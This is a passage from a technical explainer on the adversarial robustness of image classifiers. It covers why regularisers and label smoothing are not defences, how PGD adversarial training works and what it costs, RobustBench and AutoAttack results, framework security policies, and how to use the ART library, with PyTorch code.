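Augmentation changes the inputs during training, as adversarial training does, but it chooses the changes without regard to the network's weaknesses. This script can produce at most 162 versions of an image (nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and two orientations). An attacker who can change each of the image's 3,072 values by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps has up to 17 choices for each value. That allows up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits, and the attacker searches among them for one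 that the network gets wrong. Adding random noise to the training images would cover more of these possibilities, but a random change is unlikely to resemble the one that an attack finds.

### Network, loss and optimiser

Dropout switches off a random selection of a layer's outputs at each training step to reduce overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. The `model.eval()` line in the script turns off any dropout before testing, so an attacker normally faces a fixed network. Leaving dropout on would make the network's answers vary, and this noise could make an attack fail, but the attacker can get around it by averaging the gradient over many runs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excluded randomised classifiers from its public comparison of defences because they often make standard attacks harder without making the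 network much more robust.

Weight decay also targets overfitting, by pulling the weights towards zero during training. In a linear classifier, smaller weights reduce how far an attacker can shift the score, because the shift is proportional to the average size of the weights, but they also shrink the score itself. In the earlier example, the score was 0.9 and the attacker could shift it by 0.96. If weight decay halved every weight and the constant, the score would be 0.45 and the shift 0.48, so the attack would still succeed. Real weight decay also changes the relative sizes of the weights, which could help or harm robustness a little.

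Gradient clipping limits the size of a training step so that an unusual batch does not change the weights too much. It acts on the gradient with respect to the weights, but an attacker computes the gradient with respect to the image, usually after training has finished. Even a limit on the overall size of the image gradient would not affect FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs. One privacy technique clips each example's gradient separately and adds noise, which can limit the influence of a single poisoned example, but the ordinary clipping functions act on the gradient of the whole batch.

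Spectral normalisation is more closely connected to robustness. It divides a layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. If no layer in a simple chain can stretch a change in its input, a small change to the image can cause only a limited change in the scores. Researchers introduced the technique to stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks, the paired models that some practitioners confused with adversarial machine learning.

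That limit is often too loose to be useful. A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 values has a straight-line length of about 1.74. Even if the whole network had a stretching factor of 1, the gap between two classes' scores could move by up to √2 × 1.74, or about 2.46. ResNet-18 also adds each block's input to its output, which can double the stretching factor, so after eight blocks the upper limit would be 2⁸, or 256, before counting other layers. The network may be much less sensitive than this, but normalising its layers does not guarantee it. A defence based on this idea would have to limit the stretching factor of the whole network and train for score gaps larger than the attacker could close.

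Label smoothing changes the targets used in the loss. On CIFAR-10, the usual target for a cat picture is 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other nine classes. With smoothing factor α and K classes, the target becomes 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. If α is 0.1, a common choice, the CIFAR-10 targets are 0.91 and 0.01. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to work on ImageNet classification, where it was meant to improve accuracy on new images by discouraging overconfident answers. Label smoothing is the easiest of these features to mistake for a defence, because networks trained with it can do extremely well in weak tests of robustness.

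### Evaluation

The script's only test is clean accuracy, which can be high even if the network has a backdoor or no resistance to adversarial examples.

Measuring robust accuracy exactly is usually impractical because it would mean accounting for every permitted change to every image. Croce and colleagues instead use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where all earlier attacks failed. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. As with FGSM, the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

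RobustBench, the leaderboard that came out of this work, includes a normally trained WideResNet-28-10 for comparison, a larger relative of the network in the script. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack when the attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but that hardly matters here because accuracy cannot go below zero. Fu and colleagues found that a similar network's accuracy fell from 95.44% to 0% under projected gradient descent.

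The network does no better when the limit is on the total change to the image. A second RobustBench table lists 0.00% accuracy against changes with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, would be a little over 2/255 per value.

Both results assume white-box access. Few practitioners in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues gave outsiders that access, so many real attackers would find the task harder. The added difficulty depends on how many inputs they can submit and whether they can train a similar network to practise on.

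Ordinary damage to the images affects the same network much less. On RobustBench's common corruptions, which imitate natural changes such as noise and blur, the normally trained network keeps an average accuracy of 73.46%. This test is useful for problems like bad cameras and poor weather, but like a test with random noise, it doesn't measure robustness to adversarial attacks.

Choosing a network by clean accuracy can even lead a developer away from robust ones. Among the 99 entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 limit, the normally trained network ranks third by clean accuracy and joint last by robust accuracy. The two entries with higher clean accuracy each combine a robust network with another network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found a similar pattern across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. It compared 184 robust models with normally trained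 networks of the same or a closely related design, and only two of the robust models had higher clean accuracy, each by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### When a weak test shows robustness

A developer who runs an attack can still reach the wrong conclusion. Goibert (2019) reported in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that label smoothing generally improved robustness on three image datasets without increasing training time. The improvement held for FGSM and three other attacks, all of which use gradients.

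Fu and colleagues then tested label smoothing against a wider range of attacks. They used a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit and compared it with a network that had received adversarial training. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| FGSM, one step | 67.17 | 56.88 |
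| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts aimed at different classes | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| One of AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| Output Diversified Initialization, 20 varied starting points | 0.15 | 49.13 |

A developer who stopped after the third row would conclude that label smoothing was the better defence, with higher clean accuracy as well. The last row shows that almost every image had an adversarial version within the limit, which the 20-step attack had failed to find. The network's higher score against the 20-step attack than against the single-step attack was a warning sign, because 20 small steps should normally do at least as well as one large one.

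Smoothing has this effect because it limits how far the network separates the classes. Ordinary training rewards the network for increasing the gap between the correct class's score and the others without end, although the reward gets smaller and smaller. With smoothing, the loss is lowest at a particular gap. Fu and colleagues' equations imply that, if the gaps between the correct class and the other nine are equal, the best gap is

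ln((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K))

This is about 4.5 for α = 0.1 and about 0.75 for α = 0.9. Fu and colleagues used 0.9 in these tests because it gave the highest accuracy under projected gradient descent, and they saw a marked effect only above 0.3. A developer who uses the common value of 0.1 may therefore not see even the false robustness.

Because the scores are squeezed into a narrow range, the gradient can lead an attack in an unhelpful direction. Fu and colleagues attribute the success of the stronger attacks mainly to restarts, which let them try several directions. In this problem, called gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. The smoothed network also failed against adversarial examples that were made on a normally trained network and so did not depend on the smoothed network's gradients.

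*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that label smoothing can improve robustness when developers combine it with adversarial training, but that too much smoothing reduces robustness and can keep common attacks from revealing the reduction.

Researchers have also overestimated methods they designed as defences. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table includes four proposed defences whose accuracy under AutoAttack is between 0.00% and 1.35%. At least two of them add regularisation, which constrains what the network learns, and two appeared at leading conferences. Developers therefore have little reason to rely on a feature that wasn't designed for security.

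### Export

The last line of the script saves the weights to a file with `torch.save`. Saving does not remove a backdoor or change how the network responds to adversarial examples, so the deployed model keeps any weakness it had. Because `torch.save` uses pickle, the file can also put the recipient's computer at risk, depending on how they load it.

Developers often export the model to another format so that it can run without the training code. PyTorch's ExecuTorch, for example, runs models on phones and other small devices. Trail of Bits' *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (2026) examined the security of this software, including the program that loads and runs the exported files. The security of the software is separate from the accuracy of the model's answers under attack.

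Using a different format also does not guarantee that loading avoids pickle. *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026), a user submission to the vulnerability database VulDB, claims that PyTorch's function for loading exported programs can fall back to unrestricted pickle without notifying the user.

Defaults also matter when a model is serving requests. TorchServe, a PyTorch tool for running models as a service, accepts connections only from the same machine by default. This protects access to the service but not the model's answers. PyTorch's documentation warns that no further security patches are planned for TorchServe. TensorFlow runs calculations in eager mode by default, which makes errors easier to find during development. Its maintainers advise against serving models in this mode, partly because it is slower and partly because it skips some checks, although they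 expect the effect on security to be small.

### What the maintainers treat as a vulnerability

Maintainers use the frameworks' security policies to decide which of these weaknesses to fix as security problems. TensorFlow's maintainers accept only problems in uses they have described as safe. A bug that corrupts memory must also be exploitable through a harmless model of the kind that companies actually use. Users are responsible for much of the rest, including isolating untrusted models and separating customers who share a server. The maintainers also don't count it as a vulnerability if one model uses so many resources that the whole server fails.

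PyTorch 1.13.1's security policy, *Reporting Security Issues*, was seven lines long and only explained how to report a problem. The policy in version 2.6.0 has a long section on using PyTorch securely, which covers untrusted models, hostile inputs, private training data and the tools for sharing work between machines. The maintainers don't treat any of these as vulnerabilities.

PyTorch's maintainers describe a model as untrusted if its training data came from unknown sources, and they refer readers to research on data poisoning. By that standard, many models trained on pictures from the web are untrusted even when the developer wrote all the code. The maintainers also suggest guarding against bad inputs by checking data types, removing malicious scripts and converting special characters. These measures suit text and commands, but an adversarial photograph would pass all of them because it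 has the right data type and contains no script.

PyTorch's exclusion of hostile inputs also covers the wrong predictions they cause. TensorFlow's policy is most naturally read as excluding wrong predictions too, because where the maintainers discuss untrusted PNG files, the harm they describe is a malicious file that runs code on the computer. The policy is slightly less clear than PyTorch's, since the maintainers describe these files as safe to process, and someone could argue that misclassifying one is a failure in a safe use.

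A crash, by contrast, can be treated as a security vulnerability. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* lists a denial-of-service vulnerability in which an input with a dimension of size zero crashed a simple TensorFlow model. Sending an adversarial image to the same service requires no more access and may do more harm, but the software still runs as intended.

The policies also affect reports about ordinary bugs. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a denial-of-service problem in one of PyTorch's pooling functions, but notes that the problem's existence is in doubt and refers to the project's security policy. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a discussion on PyTorch's developer forum, a user asks why a high-risk warning about the tools for sharing work between machines remained after an upgrade. A reply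 points to a similar entry in the US vulnerability database that was marked "rejected", and suggests that PyTorch's policy may be the reason.

These scanners look for known vulnerabilities in software packages. They don't cover a network the developer has trained, so a project can pass the scan even if its classifier gets every attacked image wrong.

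## Adversarial training: what it adds, what it costs and why it is not the default

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its inputs, which the training program regenerates as the weights change. Bunzel calls it the most widely studied family of defences. Every framework can run it, since it needs only the gradients that ordinary training already uses. However, it takes much more computing time and usually lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs.

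### The min-max objective

The ordinary script minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause. For n training examples, the objective is

min over θ of (1/n) · Σ [ max over δ in S of J(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

Here δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. If the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, S contains every δ whose entries all lie between −8/255 and 8/255.

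The maximum inside the brackets is an attack on the current network, a search for the permitted change to an image that raises the loss most. The minimum outside is a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If training could bring the worst-case loss on an image close enough to zero, no permitted change to that image could fool the network.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The loss has many separate peaks within the permitted range, and an attack that climbs one may miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several test images from 100,000 random starting points and reached peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than theirs. Their findings about the networks they tested do not carry over to every network. The label-smoothed network that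 Fu and colleagues tested did well against a 20-step attack of this kind, although nearly all its images had adversarial versions.

The outer search involves an approximation too. Once the attack finishes, the program treats the attacked image as fixed and takes an ordinary training step on it. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that this step reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

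### Projected gradient descent

For the inner search, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which amounts to FGSM in several small steps:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value.
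5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Step 4 is the projection. With P for that step and t for the number of steps taken so far, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which can be a poor guide a short distance away. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two brightness levels each and limited the total change to eight levels in either direction. A pixel with a value of 100 could end anywhere from 92 to 108, and seven steps could cover 14 of the 16 levels in that range.

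A developer could add a ten-step version to the earlier PyTorch script like this:

```python
eps, alpha, steps = 8/255, 2/255, 10                       # added

for x, y in DataLoader(train, batch_size=128, shuffle=True):
    noise = torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)        # added
    x_adv = (x + noise).clamp(0, 1)                        # added
    for _ in range(steps):                                 # added
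        x_adv.requires_grad_()                             # added
        loss = loss_fn(model(x_adv), y)                    # added
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x_adv)           # added
        x_adv = x_adv.detach() + alpha * grad.sign()       # added
        x_adv = x_adv.clamp(x - eps, x + eps).clamp(0, 1)  # added
    optimiser.zero_grad()
    loss_fn(model(x_adv), y).backward()                    # x_adv replaces x
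    optimiser.step()
```

The nine added lines and one changed line do not alter the network, the optimiser or the data loader. The first line defines the whole threat model, and the framework cannot check whether its numbers fit the attacker the developer expects.

### What the extra steps cost

Ordinary training computes one gradient per update. Adversarial training with ten attack steps computes 11: ten for the attack and one for the weights. If computing gradients takes up most of the running time, a 10-hour run becomes a run of about 110 hours.

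This simple count is a little too high, because an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. An ordinary update takes about three, one to get the answer and the equivalent of two to compute the gradients. An attack step takes about two, so ten steps take about 20. The loop above needs about 23 forward passes per update instead of three, so a 10-hour training run would take about 77 hours.

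The training loop that Bartoldson and colleagues used needs nine times the computation of ordinary training. It uses the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image so that the developer can balance accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones. The comparison adds forward passes on the clean images and doubles the size of the final backward pass.

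Robust networks also tend to need more capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD on handwritten digits, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size. For CIFAR-10, they made their network's layers ten times wider.

Extra data also helps. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, 10,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, most of them synthetic images from generative models. From their smaller runs, they estimated that matching human accuracy under attack would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. An extrapolation that long is very uncertain, but more hardware alone could not close the gap with existing methods. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for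 Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) also found that more computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

### Cheaper variants and catastrophic overfitting

Taking fewer attack steps shortens adversarial training. Training against FGSM takes only one, so each update needs two gradients, and the run that takes 10 hours with standard training takes about 20. "Free" adversarial training repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack.

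These methods can fail suddenly, in what researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the particular attack it trains on and loses nearly all its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four single-step methods on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 and testing it with AutoAttack. RS-FGSM starts from a random point, N-FGSM adds stronger noise before its step, and lp-FGSM, the paper's own proposal, changes the shape of the step instead of adding noise. Each network faced the same limit in training and testing:

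| Training attack | Clean, limit 4/255 | Robust, limit 4/255 | Clean, limit 8/255 | Robust, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.86% | 61.58% | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 86.58% | 54.85% | 80.14% | 35.77% |
| N-FGSM | 86.34% | 59.81% | 74.73% | 41.65% |
| lp-FGSM | 85.71% | 62.12% | 79.81% | 42.43% |

At a perturbation limit of 4/255, plain FGSM training works about as well as the alternatives. At 8/255, it produces a network with no measurable robustness but the highest clean accuracy of the four, so a developer who looks only at clean accuracy would choose the network whose defence has failed. At a still larger limit, robust accuracy under RS-FGSM training also falls to 0.00%, while the other two methods stay above 20%.

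Mądry and colleagues had already seen FGSM training fail when the limit on image changes was large, and they offered an explanation. Within a small range, the loss is often nearly linear, so one large step ends near the point that many small steps would reach. Over a wider range, the loss curves, and FGSM then produces a narrow set of altered images that the network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to others.

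"Free" training has the same weakness. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 at four increasing limits. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.23% at the smallest limit, 28.04% at the next and 0.00% at the two largest, where two-step PGD training kept 18.52% and 3.77%.

Single-step training can succeed when it avoids this failure. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists a ResNet-18 trained with the random-start method at 43.21% robust accuracy and the much larger network by Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%. A developer who uses a single-step method can catch a collapse by running a multi-step attack on a few batches after each pass through the data, and then restore the last good weights.

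An FGSM test would not reveal the collapse, because FGSM is the attack the network has learned to resist. Mądry and colleagues cite an extreme example, an earlier paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then get 70% of them right.

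### AutoAttack and the best results so far

A researcher testing a new defence has to choose the number of attack steps, their size and the loss to maximise, and a poor choice makes the defence look better than it is. AutoAttack removes most of these choices, so the researcher supplies little more than the perturbation limit. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool.

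The instructions for the RobustBench software show the sequence on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Croce and colleagues use an adversarially trained network that classifies 46 of the images correctly before any attack. An ordinary PGD attack reduces this to 29. They then run two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The first maximises the usual classification loss and fools the network on 19 of the 46 images, leaving 27. The second maximises a ratio between the network's scores, so making all the scores smaller does not protect the network. It fools the network on one more image, leaving 26 of the 50, or 52%. The ordinary attack therefore missed at least three adversarial examples. Fifty images are too few to rank a network, and on the full benchmark this one has a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

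RobustBench generally excludes randomised classifiers, networks whose gradients with respect to the input are zero, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because all three can obstruct attacks without being much more robust. Croce and colleagues welcome results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, in case AutoAttack has overestimated its robustness.

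Progress on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit was steady for several years. Debenedetti and colleagues put the best robust accuracy at 44% for the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues and at 71% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, and another group raised that to 75.28% in the same year. When Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest entries still dated from 2024. These were the most robust networks in its four main tables:

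| Images | Attack limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The limit for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two robust accuracies do not show how much harder ImageNet is.

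Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set all four records in *MeanSparse* (2024) by modifying networks that had already received adversarial training. Each channel of a network layer produces a range of values. MeanSparse replaces any value close to the channel's average with the average itself, on the theory that these small variations carry little useful information but can help an attacker. The method needs only one pass through the training data to find the averages, which took under two minutes for two CIFAR-10 networks. Amini and colleagues say it is not effective on networks with standard training.

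Replacing values in this way also removes some of the gradient, and gradient masking has inflated many earlier results. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the improvement also appears against black-box attacks, and that attacks designed for MeanSparse reduce robust accuracy only slightly. Those results are reassuring, but Amini and colleagues were testing their own defence, so the 73.71% that the same CIFAR-10 network scored before modification is the more cautious figure.

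A perfect score on this benchmark is probably impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. If people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy would be about 90%. The attack had made some images ambiguous and turned others into convincing pictures of a different class. Using the three people's answers and those of the language model GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 such images invalid. Excluding these would raise the network's robust accuracy from about 74% to 79.49%. A study with three insiders can give only a rough estimate of human performance, but invalid images clearly account for some of the network's errors.

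### When the attacker ignores the limits

Adversarial training prepares a network for the changes in S, but an attacker can make others. The simplest is a larger change of the same kind. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did as well or better when attacks had a smaller limit than the one used in training, but the digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply when the limit was slightly larger.

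Adversarial training can also fail against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that can change up to 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels to any colour. One WideResNet-28-10 had been adversarially trained against changes of limited Euclidean length, which can easily spread over the whole image. The stronger few-pixel attacks reduced its accuracy to below 10%. A smaller network trained on few-pixel attacks kept about 35% accuracy against the same attacks, so training for the right threat model helped but left most images vulnerable.

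Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on images altered by natural conditions such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The normally trained network got 74.4% right, while three networks adversarially trained for per-value limits got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable example, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage. But a developer of outdoor cameras could make the product worse by adding the defence without testing it in bad weather.

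Adversarial training can also give some protection against kinds of changes that were not used in training. The digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues, for instance, resisted changes of limited Euclidean length, though it was not trained on them. A developer cannot know in advance how far this protection will extend, and real attackers may ignore such limits, as the makers of the phishing pages did. Even moving a picture one pixel to the left can change pixel values along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255.

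### How common attacks must be

Suppose a company can choose between two image classifiers. The figures are invented:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 2% |
| Robust | 89% | 55% |

The robust model makes seven more errors per 100 clean inputs and 53 fewer per 100 attacked ones. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, it makes fewer errors overall when

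0.53p > 0.07(1 − p), or p > 0.07 / 0.60 ≈ 11.7%

Few services receive attacks at that rate, so on a simple count of errors the standard model would usually win. But errors can differ in cost. If the company loses 20 times as much from an error on an attacked input, the condition becomes

20 × 0.53p > 0.07(1 − p), or p > 0.07 / 10.67 ≈ 0.66%

At an attack rate of 1%, 10,000 inputs contain 9,900 clean ones and 100 attacks. The standard model makes 396 errors on the clean inputs and 98 on the attacks, and the robust model makes 1,089 and 45. The robust model makes more than twice as many errors in total. But if an error on a clean input costs £1 and an error on an attack costs £20, the robust model's errors cost £1,989 and the standard model's cost £2,356.

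With RobustBench's figures, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.5% if all errors count equally. It compares a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, which scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack, with the CIFAR-10 record holder for the 8/255 limit. This comparison favors the robust network, which is much larger and had far more training data. Bunzel gives 99.5% as the best clean accuracy of any normally trained network on CIFAR-10. If that network also scored 0% under attack, the threshold would be about 7.3%.

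These thresholds assume that the attack rate stays the same whichever model the company uses, but people may attack more often once they learn that a model is easy to fool. They may also need only one success. An attacker who can try three different images against the invented robust model has about an 83% chance that at least one will work, if outcomes are independent (1 − 0.55³). A spammer who needs most messages to get through gains much less from extra attempts. An attacker without white-box access may do worse against both models, which would change the 53-point benefit in a way that can't be predicted from benchmark figures.

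### Whether frameworks should ship a robust default

The first difficulty in making adversarial training a framework's default is that the framework may not supply the training loop. Keras's maintainers could add the attack to the `fit` method, but PyTorch users normally write the loop themselves, so PyTorch's maintainers have no setting to change.

The maintainers would also have to choose a threat model for everyone. A limit of 8/255 makes some sense for photographs but none for bank records, where a fraudster can misstate an income but cannot alter a repayment history. A framework receives only tensors and cannot determine whether they contain photographs or bank records. Even with photographs, it could apply the wrong limit, because many developers rescale images before training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. A limit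 of 8/255 on the rescaled values would allow changes of only about 2/255 in the original picture.

Lost accuracy is another objection. In Bunzel's comparison with normally trained networks of similar design, robust networks lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include old defences, so a new one might lose less. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. But Bunzel took many of the ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe although a better one existed, which makes the loss on that dataset look smaller. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a loss of two points as insurance, while a loss of ten could make a model unusable. If robust training were the default, developers whose systems no outsider can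 reach would lose accuracy for no benefit, and their computing bill would be seven to eleven times as large.

Supporters of a robust default can point to other software, where secure defaults have protected people who did not know they were at risk. Until late 2014, Python's standard library checked a website's certificate during an encrypted connection only if the developer asked it to, so an impostor could pose as the site. The maintainers then made the check automatic, which protected programs whose developers had never thought about certificates. Microsoft turned on the Windows XP firewall by default in a 2004 update.

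They can also point out that developers rarely use optional protection. Adversarial training has been public for years and takes about ten lines of code, yet only one of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had ever implemented any defence.

The evidence about optional protection is strong, but the comparison with certificates is weaker. Checking a certificate has almost no effect on an honest user, and nearly every program needs the same check, whereas adversarial training makes a model worse for honest users, and the right version depends on the attacker. These are good reasons to leave it off by default in a general framework. The case for turning it on by default is stronger in a specialised product, such as a face-recognition library for door locks, because its makers know the inputs, what an attacker could change and roughly how serious a mistake would be.

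Maintainers could help developers in several ways without making adversarial training the default. They could build in an option that stays off until the developer sets a perturbation limit. This would save work, prevent coding mistakes and force the developer to state a threat model, but separate libraries already offer packaged versions. Maintainers could also distribute pretrained robust networks, as RobustBench does, so that developers with a standard task would not have to train their own. Neither option would reach developers who have never heard of the problem.

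`fit` could reach these developers by ending with a printed warning that nobody has tested the model against adversarial inputs. The warning would take almost no work to add and would correct the belief that some security analysts expressed in the Microsoft interviews. But it would appear after every run, including the many for which it is irrelevant, and people soon stop reading messages like that.

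A robustness test is more informative, because it measures the robustness of the developer's own model. It also takes much less computation than adversarial training. A 20-step PGD attack needs about 41 forward passes per image by the counting method of Bartoldson and colleagues. Testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would add about 9% to the computation for the earlier script's 30 passes through the training data, and testing a sample of 1,000 would add about 1%. The test would still need a perturbation limit that suits the data, so it could run automatically only for familiar kinds of input, such as photographs with a known range of values.

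Most people who train an image classifier in the ordinary way would see a score close to zero in such a test. That would show that the model is not robust, though a high score would not prove that it is.

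## Robustness libraries outside the core frameworks

Developers can install free libraries to test a network against attacks or train it to resist them. The best known are CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Installing one does not protect a network, because the developer still has to choose an attack or defence and write code that uses it.

### CleverHans, Foolbox and ART

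Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM with two colleagues in 2014, started CleverHans with Nicolas Papernot in 2016. They named it after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. The code used to be in TensorFlow's GitHub account, and Anaconda's *cleverhans* page still links to that address. A developer who saw the link could easily mistake CleverHans for part of TensorFlow.

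Foolbox came out of the Bethge Lab at the University of Tübingen in 2017 and provides only attacks. According to its PyPI page, its developers rewrote version 3 so that the same attack code runs directly on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX models.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes ART, which IBM researchers built, as a library for both researchers and developers of real systems. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, it deals with four threats: altered inputs, poisoned training data, theft of a model through queries, and attacks on the privacy of the training data. IBM gave the project to a Linux Foundation body in 2020, and the US defence research agency DARPA has paid for some of the work.

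Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, counted the attacks and defences in 28 tools, including these three:

| Library | Attacks | Defences | Deep-learning frameworks | Latest release as of mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 18 | 1 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 4.0.0, July 2021 |
| Foolbox | 55 | 0 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 3.3.4, more than two years old |
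| ART | 74 | 37 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras | 1.20.1, July 2025 |

Totals like these can be higher than the number of distinct attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, for example, lists PGD four times, once as a general entry and once each for NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

ART also supports libraries for other kinds of model, such as scikit-learn and XGBoost, but PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* does not list JAX. The documentation still names TensorFlow 1 and the older framework MXNet, but the maintainers have removed support for both, along with the attacks that worked only with them, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*.

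ART's documented defences include label smoothing and the random-start version of single-step adversarial training, both of which can leave a network with almost no resistance to strong attacks. ART includes such methods partly so that researchers can compare them, but a developer who treats the list as recommendations could easily pick a poor defence.

### Defending a PyTorch model with ART

The code below adversarially trains the network from the earlier CIFAR-10 script, using the same loss and optimiser. It assumes the images and labels are in NumPy arrays, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

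```python
import numpy as np
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent, AutoAttack
from art.defences.trainer import AdversarialTrainer

# 1. Wrap the model
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model, loss=loss_fn, optimizer=optimiser,
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10, clip_values=(0.0, 1.0))

# 2. Choose the attack and its limits
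attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255,
    max_iter=10, num_random_init=1, batch_size=128)

# 3. Train on attacked images
trainer = AdversarialTrainer(classifier, attacks=attack, ratio=1.0)
trainer.fit(x_train, y_train, batch_size=128, nb_epochs=30)

# 4. Measure clean and robust accuracy
def accuracy(x):
    return (classifier.predict(x).argmax(axis=1) == y_test).mean()

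test_attack = AutoAttack(classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=8/255,
                         eps_step=2/255, batch_size=128)
print(accuracy(x_test))
print(accuracy(test_attack.generate(x_test, y_test)))
```

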